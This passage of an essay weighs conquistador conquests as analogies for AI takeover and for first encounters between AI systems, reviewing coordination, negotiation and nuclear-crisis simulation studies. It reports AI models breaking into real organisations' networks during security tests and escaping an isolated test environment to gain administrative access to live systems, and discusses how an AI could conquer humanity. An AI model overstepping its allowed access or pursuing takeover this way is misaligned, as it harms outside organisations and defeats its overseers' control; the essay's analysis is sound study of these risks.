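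This is a fair warning against judging an army by a list of its equipment. It also weakens his second point, because an advantage that proves huge in battle is not a small one. The gap can also be exaggerated. HistoryNet describes a battle in which Tlaxcalan soldiers forced the Spaniards onto the defensive, and doubts the Spanish claim to have killed 20 or 25 enemies for each man lost. The Tlaxcalans' obsidian blades were fragile but sharper than steel, and reportedly beheaded two horses with one stroke each.

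A reader offered a better example for Kokotajlo's argument. At Plassey in 1757, the English East India Company, heavily outnumbered, defeated the ruler of Bengal after the ruler's commander, Mir Jafar, agreed to change sides. The Company went on to control one of the richest provinces in India without the help of an epidemic and with a much smaller technological lead than Cortés had. But the Company had been in India for a century and a half, and the Mughal empire was breaking up.

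### Whose victory was it?

Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. But by Kokotajlo's own figures, the armies in the final siege were roughly similar in size, with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies fighting 80,000 to 300,000 Mexica warriors. He is right that the Spanish state never committed its strength, but private ships kept bringing reinforcements, so Cortés's original 500 men were the advance party of a much larger society.

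One reader suggested that the exploitation had been mutual, since Tlaxcala had found a new way to beat an old enemy and then lost the struggle for power that followed. Kokotajlo asked why a clever local ruler had not won instead by using one Spanish faction against another, since the conquistadors were quarrelling too. Other readers replied that a small group finds it easier to stay united, and that any approach to Cortés's men would have had to go through Malintzin. Kokotajlo pointed out that there had still been chances, when Spaniards were prisoners, cut off or fighting each other.

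The Mexica did see one of those chances when Narváez came to arrest Cortés, but they could hardly have foreseen how quickly Cortés would win. Settlers and epidemics later did more to weaken Tlaxcala than anyone's cunning did.

Kokotajlo had also written that the Spaniards betrayed their allies in violation of treaties. In a later note on a LessWrong copy of *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he says he isn't sure this was true.

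If anything, the importance of the allies strengthens his suggestion about AI advisers, because it means that an AI in Cortés's position would need people who expected to gain from helping it. But it weakens the comparison of sizes, because an AI that recruits half the world is no longer a small force.

### Practice, cunning and hostages

Kokotajlo says the conquerors knew which outrages local people would tolerate, but Pedro de Alvarado's massacre at the Toxcatl festival and Cortés's blunder into a war with Tlaxcala suggest otherwise.

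Experience did not reliably produce success either. Narváez had helped conquer Cuba before he failed in Mexico and Florida, De Soto had been at Cajamarca before his own failure, and James Cook had taken hostages on other islands before he tried to take one in Hawai'i. These men had learned a method from practice, and some of them kept using it where it did not suit the circumstances.

Covey explains Cajamarca by saying that Pizarro was following an old custom of capturing nobles for ransom, which accounts for much of what Kokotajlo calls cunning. Someone following that custom doesn't need to read his opponent well, as long as the opponent's government depends on one person and that person comes within reach. The idea of seizing a ruler was not new to Atahualpa, whose own generals had just captured his brother, although some readers of Kokotajlo's essay thought that kidnapping an emperor at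 a meeting lay entirely outside the Incas' frame of reference.

The evidence better supports a narrower version of the claim, that the Spaniards knew more about people like the Mexica and Incas than the Mexica and Incas knew about people like the Spaniards. Pizarro had talked to Cortés before sailing. A commenter on the essay also pointed to Japan, which faced a large technological gap in the 1850s and kept its independence. Japan could learn from Dutch reports and China's example, which fits Kokotajlo's view, although Perry wanted much less from Japan than Pizarro wanted from Peru.

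### Were the cases chosen for their outcome?

Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of cherry-picking, and replied that he had not heard of Afonso until the morning he began writing. He had predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third such conqueror at about the same time, and then looked for one. This was a real prediction, but searching for another success cannot show how many similar ventures failed.

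One reader gave the example of Juan Ponce de León, who failed to plant a colony in Florida in 1521 and died of a wound from the fighting there. The reader said that only a catalogue of every armed expedition to the Americas would show how often they failed. Kokotajlo guessed that there had been one or two failures of similar size for each success, but added that the two greatest American empires had both fallen at the first attempt. That is generous, because the Mexica drove Cortés out once before he won, and Pizarro's 1532 voyage was his third along the Pacific coast.

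How much the failed conquests matter depends on the conclusion being drawn. One clear case is enough to show that a small force can sometimes conquer a large society, and no number of failures refutes that. Even a one-in-three chance of an AI taking over the world would be alarming. But the failures, such as Narváez's in Florida, suggest that the famous victories depended on finding a centralised empire with discontented subjects. Three successes also give no basis for estimating how often an AI would win.

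### The argument about disease

The longest exchange on LessWrong was about smallpox. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that epidemics had destroyed the American empires and that technology and strategy had mattered relatively little. He noted that Europeans conquered most of Africa, where people had resistance to Eurasian diseases, only in the late nineteenth century. If he was right, the conquest of the Americas was a reason to worry about an AI engineering a pandemic, but not about an AI with slightly better weapons and advice.

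Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso. He also argued that if a society is 10,000 times as strong as its attacker, an epidemic that destroys 90 percent of its strength still leaves it 1,000 times as strong, so the conquest remains surprising. Barnett thought this far too simple, because a society that loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command, and the survivors may be sick, blind or starving. Its power to act therefore falls by much more than 90 percent.

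Kokotajlo partly conceded the point by adding a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He later withdrew the caveat after reading what he called three giant history books. He had already said in a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that he now knew much more about the history and that his overall opinion had not changed.

In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down his expectations before reading Prescott's histories of the two conquests and scored them afterwards. He had been 80 percent confident he would conclude that Cortés had better than a one in ten chance of success without disease. After reading Prescott, he thought the chance was certainly above one in ten and possibly above one in two. He was surprised by how good Mexica intelligence had been, and left open whether the Mexica had been worse at diplomacy.

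The test has two weaknesses. Kokotajlo judged his own answers against criteria that one reader called vague, and Prescott, who relied on the conquistadors' own accounts, was a poor source on whether they were cunning. Kokotajlo's estimate for Cortés also partly assumes that Cortés ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, which Townsend gives good reasons to doubt. A reader who had compiled a reading list for people making historical analogies urged Kokotajlo to try Restall and Sharman instead. Kokotajlo thought them worth reading, but answered that if an AI could do to humanity what the Spaniards did to the Mexica, the word "conquest" was good enough for his purpose.

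Kokotajlo had a stronger case than Barnett on the timing in Mexico, since Cortés was inside Tenochtitlan, with Tlaxcala on his side, before smallpox appeared. But the caveat Kokotajlo withdrew covered political disorder as well as disease. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war, and Cortés found cities that hated their rulers. Kokotajlo's stronger reply, in the same exchange, was that such disorder is common enough for an ambitious outsider to wait for it. He could have kept the caveat and used this point to argue that its condition is easily met.

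### Guns and Aztecs in 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, and they compare fighting one to "the Aztecs facing down guns". They write that a superintelligence would probably attack with strange technology that people had not thought possible, as has usually happened when groups with different levels of technology meet. Lincoln Quirk quotes the passage, from a chapter called "We'd Lose", in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*

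Kokotajlo's argument that an AI could win with a small advantage depends on the Spanish advantage having been small, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares need it to have been overwhelming. The conquest of Mexico fits their argument somewhat better than his.

Guns are still the wrong example. After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo ranked horses, steel armour and steel weapons above guns. The Mexica also soon understood what guns did, but they could not make them or stop ships from bringing more. Cajamarca gives more support to the fear of being baffled by AI, because the Incas there had seen the horses and still did not imagine a cavalry charge in a closed square.

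Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, made the general claim more strongly when he told a guest that a group with swords will always lose to a group with guns. At Isandlwana, an army that fought mostly with spears destroyed a British camp defended with rifles. But Britain won the war within six months, so the claim holds up better for wars than for battles. Yudkowsky and Soares could also answer that the gap between people and a superintelligence would be far wider than any in history. In that case, the history only illustrates their argument, which depends on the technologies they expect AI to develop. Their online *Resources for Chapter 6* discusses those technologies.

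The comparison also relies on the assumption that the stronger side wants to conquer. The Spaniards' motives are clear, since they came for gold, land and subjects. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would choose to. Evidence about Cortés can't settle that question, particularly since humans train AI systems, while the Mexica had no part in forming Cortés's aims.

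Other reviewers question the book's reasoning more broadly. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains of examples that "don't quite make sense" and premises the book does not fully explain. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats as unsettled whether an AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, which Yudkowsky and Soares call an easy prediction. Barnett returns to the subject with Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They call the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but object that it lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect.

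Claire Zabel, who has worked on funding for AI safety, considers conquest from the weaker side's perspective in *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*. After reading a novel about the Mexica, she could not say, even with five centuries of hindsight, what Moctezuma should have done. Killing Cortés might have gained time or provoked worse revenge. She also compares New Zealand with Australia. The Māori quickly acquired firearms, built strong fortifications and had chiefs with whom the British could negotiate. They lost most of their land, but kept more land and legal standing than Aboriginal Australians did. Britain also settled New Zealand about fifty years later than Australia, when colonial violence had become more embarrassing at home.

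Zabel suggests that a weaker side should learn the stronger one's language and factions, adopt its technology fast, and show it how damaging a fight would be, preferably without starting one. The last suggestion is the hardest to follow. Britain sent more troops after Cetshwayo showed how much damage he could do, whereas Italy made peace after Adwa. Zabel asks historians to correct her, and thinks the best strategy often remains unclear even in hindsight.

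### Columbus and the aliens

People had argued for decades over the same analogy in debates about extraterrestrials. Jared Diamond warned in 1991 against advertising Earth's position to aliens who might treat humans as Europeans had treated other peoples. In a 2010 television series, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that an alien visit might turn out for humans much as Columbus's landing had for Native Americans. He imagined nomads who had used up their own planet's resources and were looking for other planets to colonise.

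Anthropologists who study the search for extraterrestrial life have criticized the analogy between alien contact and conquest. John Traphagan argues that contact would most likely mean a signal from many light-years away, so people would spend years studying a distant culture rather than meeting it in person. This objection does not weaken the comparison with AI, which is already here. Kathryn Denning's criticism applies much better to AI. She argues that the predictions rely on a simplified, popular version of what happened when Europeans met other peoples, while the encounters varied a great deal and historians keep revising their accounts of them.

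## What a first meeting between AI powers would share with these cases

Denning's objection to simplified history applies to most casual analogies. In *Thinking in Time*, the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May gave officials a method for using analogies more carefully. As War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes it, officials start by listing what they know about their situation, what is unclear and what they only presume. When someone brings up an analogy, they list its similarities and differences before drawing a lesson. *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) recommends doing this with several past cases, which makes people less likely to rely on one vivid story.

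Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, studied American decisions on Vietnam in 1965, when officials compared the war to Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. He argues that leaders use analogies to work out what they are facing, not only to justify what they have already decided. A bad analogy can therefore change a decision. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, applies Khong's work to the Obama administration's comparison of Afghanistan with Vietnam, and quotes him on leaders choosing analogies "on the basis of superficial similarities".

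The superficial similarity between AI and the conquistadors is that each is a small, clever newcomer facing a large, baffled host. Two AI powers would not meet this way if they were rough equals.

What a first meeting would share with these cases depends on whether the AI powers are states or companies armed with AI, or AI systems that deal with each other directly. The governments and companies have dealt with each other for decades, but it is unclear how good their unreleased systems are and how firmly they control them. Most versions of the analogy involve a single moment of meeting, which is already wrong for AI systems. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) points out that coding tools such as Cursor have models from different companies working on the same program. But these systems have not yet met while in charge of something their makers would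 fight over.

| Feature | Encounters such as Cajamarca | States or companies armed with AI | AI systems dealing with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common language | One or two interpreters, or none | Professional translators, shared technical terms | Same languages, much of the same training text |
| Knowledge of the other's past | Almost none | Extensive | Extensive about older models, slight about a new one |
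| Visibility of strength | Men and horses in view, reinforcements hidden | Data centres in view, unreleased models hidden | Hidden until the system acts |
| Speed of decision | Days to months | Hours to months, unless their systems act first | Seconds |
| Learning from small clashes | Often too late | Good, if companies disclose them | Depends on developers finding and correcting the error |
| Third parties | Allies and interpreters with their own aims | Allies, regulators, outside evaluators | Human supervisors, other agents |
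| Inspection and binding promises | Hostages, oaths, treaties | Treaties and audits | Code that the other side could read or run |

### Estimates that age in months

The United States and China are much more like Germany and Russia in 1914 than like Cortés and Moctezuma. Each knows what the other means by a treaty or a threat, but they could still badly misjudge each other's strength.

The Zulu commanders of 1879 relied on a lesson about white soldiers that was forty-one years old, but an estimate of AI strength can be badly out of date after eight months. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of small unfamiliar game worlds. Humans could solve all of them, and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.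 With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, it scored 100 percent. A rival who tested the model without the right tools around it would underrate it, as the 30-point gap between the two setups shows. However, a puzzle score doesn't measure military power, and armies take longer to change than models do.

When estimates go out of date this fast, the bargaining range can disappear. Suppose two states agree in March that A would win a conflict with probability 0.5, and that their combined losses from fighting would equal 0.2 of the prize. By November a new system has raised A's chance to 0.75, but only A knows this. Their estimates now differ by 0.25, more than the combined losses, so no settlement suits both. A could close the gap by demonstrating the system, but that might help B copy it or defend against it. Japan had the same difficulty convincing Russia in 1904.

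Fearon's commitment problem applies at least as well to a state that expects its AI to be much stronger next year as it did to Cortés, who was waiting for ships.

### A light with two natural meanings

Experiments on AI systems that meet as strangers often begin with games in which both players want the same result, so a failure cannot come from greed or hostility. In the "lever game" from *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that trained together settled on one of the nine and scored 1.0. When they met agents from another training run, they failed completely. Two players choosing at random among the nine would match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11.

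Hu and colleagues avoided this problem with a training method called other-play, which stops an agent from relying on differences that are only labels. The agent then has no way to single out one of the nine equal levers, so it chooses the odd one. Agents trained this way scored 0.9 with both training partners and strangers, a tenth of a point less than they would have scored by matching on one of the other nine.

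Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that other-play can leave several solutions that are equally good but incompatible. A tie-breaking rule fixes this, but the rule is an arbitrary convention that the strangers would have to share. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how well the method works when agents are programmed differently. They built 22 versions of an other-play program and dropped the 11 whose agents played badly even with their own training partners. In a cooperative game called Yokai, agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, compared with 4.89 for separately trained agents from the same version. This is encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions and used the same learning rule in each, so the agents in effect shared part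 of a frame before they met.

Hayler and colleagues tested language models with no special training for such games on one called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. The pair earns 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, but she and Bob haven't agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees the pair a net 5. If p is the chance that Bob reads the light as she intends, using it earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, which is more than 5 only when p is above 75 percent.

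Alice has no good reason to be that confident in a stranger, but many leading models used the light anyway. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote that neither meaning was inherently better, then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the "natural convention". Gemini scored well when paired with copies of itself but badly with other models. Pairs of different models generally scored well below the safe 5 points.

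Lockhart's term "double mistaken identity" fits this closely. The models had the same rules in the same language and had been trained on much of the same text. This may even have made the error more likely, by giving each model a plausible reason to treat its choice as obvious. Some agents that wrote programs to play the game relied on alphabetical order, which puts cat before dog in English but dog (*Hund*) before cat (*Katze*) in German.

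More capable models did not reliably perform better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, correctly removed the wall, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall about 5 percent of the time, down from about 75 percent, even though it had no consistent code to share with the copy. GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of the study's nine games.

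Two AIs can also fail to coordinate because they behave the same way. Hayler and colleagues based one game on a 2024 video in which two Waymo cars meet at a narrow passage and each waits for the other. Waiting works well with human drivers, because they go first.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. More than 20 models answered questions from an earlier experiment in which people in Amsterdam and Nottingham tried to pick the same answer without talking. The models often did as well as the humans or better. They did worse on the Nottingham questions, where the answer that stood out depended more on culture, and longer reasoning did not help. One model often argued at length and then chose the first item on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order.

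The two studies are more compatible than their headline findings suggest. When one answer stands out, shared training text helps models find it. In Cat & Dog, the two meanings of the light are mirror images, so nothing in the text can settle which is right. The models failed to notice that they had not agreed on a meaning.

When Hayler and colleagues gave the models a short shared instruction not to rely on arbitrary conventions, the models consistently removed the wall. The instruction reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games that required players to build a convention as they went along, it made the models too cautious to try building one.

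### Two fair agents who get nothing

Players who want different things can fail to agree even when both are trying to be fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) uses a game with two possible agreements. One gives the players 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. If they choose differently, both get nothing. An agent trained to maximise the total chooses the first agreement and an agent trained to help whoever is worse off chooses the second, so they score zero when they play each other.

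The historical bargaining models leave out this failure. The two sides agree on who would win a fight, and there is a range of settlements both could accept, but they have no common idea of which one is reasonable. In another of the team's games, agents sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. Frere treated Cetshwayo's conduct similarly, though for more selfish reasons.

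Agents that could switch between several ideas of fairness did much better, and failed only when they had none in common. But an agent that accepts more than one idea of fairness ends up following whichever of them a stubborn partner insists on. Perry's negotiators got their consul partly because Edo was the more flexible side. The experiments also gave each agent full knowledge of what the other wanted, which strangers don't have.

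More recent studies have language models negotiate in words. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. The division of the gains shifted by 7 to 18 percentage points depending on which company's model was on which side, and by about 35 points with differences in how well each side could tolerate delay. When GPT-5.2 bargained with itself, the buyer got 37.9 percent of the gains, but that result did not hold when it bargained with other models. A developer that tests its negotiator only against copies of itself could therefore misjudge how it will perform against other models.

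*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that the choice of seller model affected the result much more than the choice of buyer model. When the old model GPT-3.5 was selling, the price cuts won by the strongest and weakest buyers differed by only 2.6 points. These are ordinary commercial negotiations with prices and familiar roles, so they show unequal skill within a shared frame. They provide little evidence about systems that disagree over what they are negotiating.

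### Whose convention wins

Strangers can also build conventions as they go, as Wendt expected. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired 24 agents at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list of ten. The agents had no indication that they were part of a larger group. In most populations, everyone was using the same name within about 15 rounds. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. The share needed to overturn the convention was 2 percent in one case and 67 percent in another.

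Every agent in a population was the same model, so this was closer to a village settling on a custom than to two societies meeting. Some of the agreement in such games may come from habits the agents share from the start rather than from learning. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), five models matched in every one of their first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list.

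Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, put different models in a group, gave each its own meaningless label, such as "fmhja", and watched which label the group adopted. The prompt offered no reward and contained no instruction to agree. In all seven model families they tried, the most capable model's label won most often. With two labels, the stronger model's label won 67 to 83 percent of the time.

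The stronger model prevailed without the rewards or punishments that the stronger side uses in Wendt's theory. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that it changes its view more slowly because it more consistently repeats whichever view is most common in its memory. The Mexica did not learn to see Charles V as their natural lord this easily, but unlike the models, they had a great deal to lose.

Most of these groups mixed large and small models from one company. When the researchers combined three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39, 36 and 25 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Two equally strong AI systems might therefore reach a common convention without anyone being able to predict whose.

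### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved simultaneously. Each model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

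The models reasoned about each other at length and often predicted well, but they misread restraint. GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models. It won six of eight games with a deadline, partly because opponents that had seen it hold back did not predict that it would attack. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real attack, but still predicted only a threat.

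The models made some of the errors that Jervis described in human leaders. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, while at middle levels they went further than announced 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, but Payne thinks it was a deliberate strategy. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and the other side could not tell them from deliberate moves. Threats often failed too, with opponents backing down after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to full surrender.

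The win rates rest on very few games. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effects. He gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable, which may explain some of the wild behaviour. The pattern of misreading is more convincing than the ranking of the models. Both sides had the same language and the same list of moves, so a common frame did not prevent the misreading. But the models were playing a game with a winner, and they might act differently if they thought real cities were at risk.

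### A simulation that was real

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a game. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Infosecurity Magazine reported a fourth case in September. Anthropic had initially missed it in a search of 141,000 transcripts, and found no further cases in a wider search of 481 million.

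Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the test to the open internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

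This matches Jervis's most basic hypothesis, that people fit new information to the theory they already hold. The humans had given the models the theory that the network was a simulation, and a realistic simulation would contain many of the same clues as a real network. The models should still have checked, because mistaking a real network for a simulation would do much more harm than the reverse. As with the stranger at the gate, even a small chance that the target was real should have stopped them.

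The organisations that were broken into were not playing. If one of them had been a foreign ministry, its staff would have seen an American company's system breaking in and might reasonably have suspected that Washington had ordered it, as Berlin did over Samoa in the 1880s. An AI agent could provoke that suspicion within minutes, before anyone at the company knew what it had done.

OpenAI had also disclosed, on 21 July, that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. Minegishi and colleagues mention that the models gained administrative access to the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated with each other in the process. Four known cases at Anthropic are very few among so many transcripts, but a single intrusion into the wrong network could start a crisis.

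These clashes were small, unlike Atahualpa's first one with the Spaniards, and they left complete written records. Anthropic could read what its models had written at each step and correct the setup before anything worse happened.

### Reading the other side's program

Moctezuma could not see what Cortés was thinking, but one program can read another's source code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes games in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's code before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that players whose programs can read each other can cooperate even if they play only once. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and betrays it otherwise.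 If both submit this program, neither gains by changing it.

The promise is binding because it is written into the program that acts. But a single extra space in one copy breaks the match. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews later attempts to make such cooperation less fragile, including programs that reason about or simulate each other. Simulation helps when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also make both sides worse off by allowing new kinds of threat.

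Reading code has proved harder in practice than in theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament whose top programs ignored their opponents' code. AI has since made the analysis easier. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves the outcome of every pairing in a library of eight programs, and an AI agent wrote some of the proofs.

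Those programs are tiny, whereas a large language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them how the model will behave in a crisis. A rival with a copy of the model could run it through thousands of simulated crises, which no Inca general could do with Pizarro. But GPT-5.2's change of style under a deadline suggests that simulations help only if they resemble the real crisis.

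Menelik and Antonelli declared that their two texts of the Treaty of Wuchale agreed perfectly, but the texts differed. An AI power could similarly display a peaceful system and run another. To rule this out, someone would have to inspect the computers, and a state that relied on secret systems would have strong reasons to refuse.

### Evaluators and a hotline

Outside evaluators might do some of that checking. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, eight weeks to investigate the break-ins, with an option to extend. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had also given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November,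 OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, which may publish their findings subject to redactions and requests for delay.

Earlier powers had informants, but none quite like these evaluators. The closest parallel is the Dutch at Nagasaki, who told Edo the truth about the Opium War and still met with suspicion because they had a monopoly to protect. Evaluators have no such monopoly, but they depend on the companies for access. The Chinese government may not trust an American nonprofit's report on an American company, even if the report is honest. Evaluators that both sides accept would be much more useful between rival states, but neither company's arrangement provides them.

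Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. The incident channel is close to the hotline in Fey and Ramsay's argument, and a similar one would have been valuable in Samoa, or between Natal and London in 1878. But the Zulu kings also had a channel to Natal, and their many messages about the border achieved almost nothing.

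After an intrusion by an AI agent, the obvious message for its government to send is that the agent acted without orders, but a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Handing over the agent's full transcripts would be more convincing, because they would expose methods that a guilty government would want to hide. This fits Fearon's idea of a costly signal. The transcripts would arrive long after the agent had acted, so they would be more useful for limiting retaliation than for preventing damage.

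### How far the comparison goes

The best argument for the analogy is that an experiment with AI models has reproduced the most characteristic error of first encounters. Historians describe people who assume their own signals are natural and never suspect that the other side has different ones. Gemini and GPT-5.2 made the same mistake with a light bulb. They shared a language and wanted the same result, so ignorance of the other side's words cannot have been the cause. AI systems with similar training could be unusually prone to such hidden differences, as were the Nahuas and Spaniards Lockhart describes, and the states that own them could discover the misunderstanding only when something went wrong.

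The analogy also applies to capabilities. Governments that study a rival's intentions closely but rely on months-old test scores for its AI systems would risk misjudging what the rival can do, as Atahualpa did with the Spaniards.

However, the societies that met in 1519 and 1532 had developed apart for thousands of years, while people built all the AI systems within a few years of each other and from much of the same material. People can also test the systems, correct them and share what they find. A few sentences of common instructions repaired the failure in Cat & Dog. Atahualpa and Valverde had no such simple remedy, only a legal text that Valverde alone had heard of. Most of the coordination experiments also forbid the players to talk, whereas outside the laboratory one system could ask another what its light meant and understand the answer.

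That objection is very strong for systems that want to cooperate. It is much weaker for rivals, who have reasons to lie about what their signals mean, as Claude's announcements in Payne's games showed. For states armed with AI, the July crisis and the wars of 1879 and 1896 are therefore generally closer analogies than 1519, because those governments could talk to each other and still misjudged what the other side would do.
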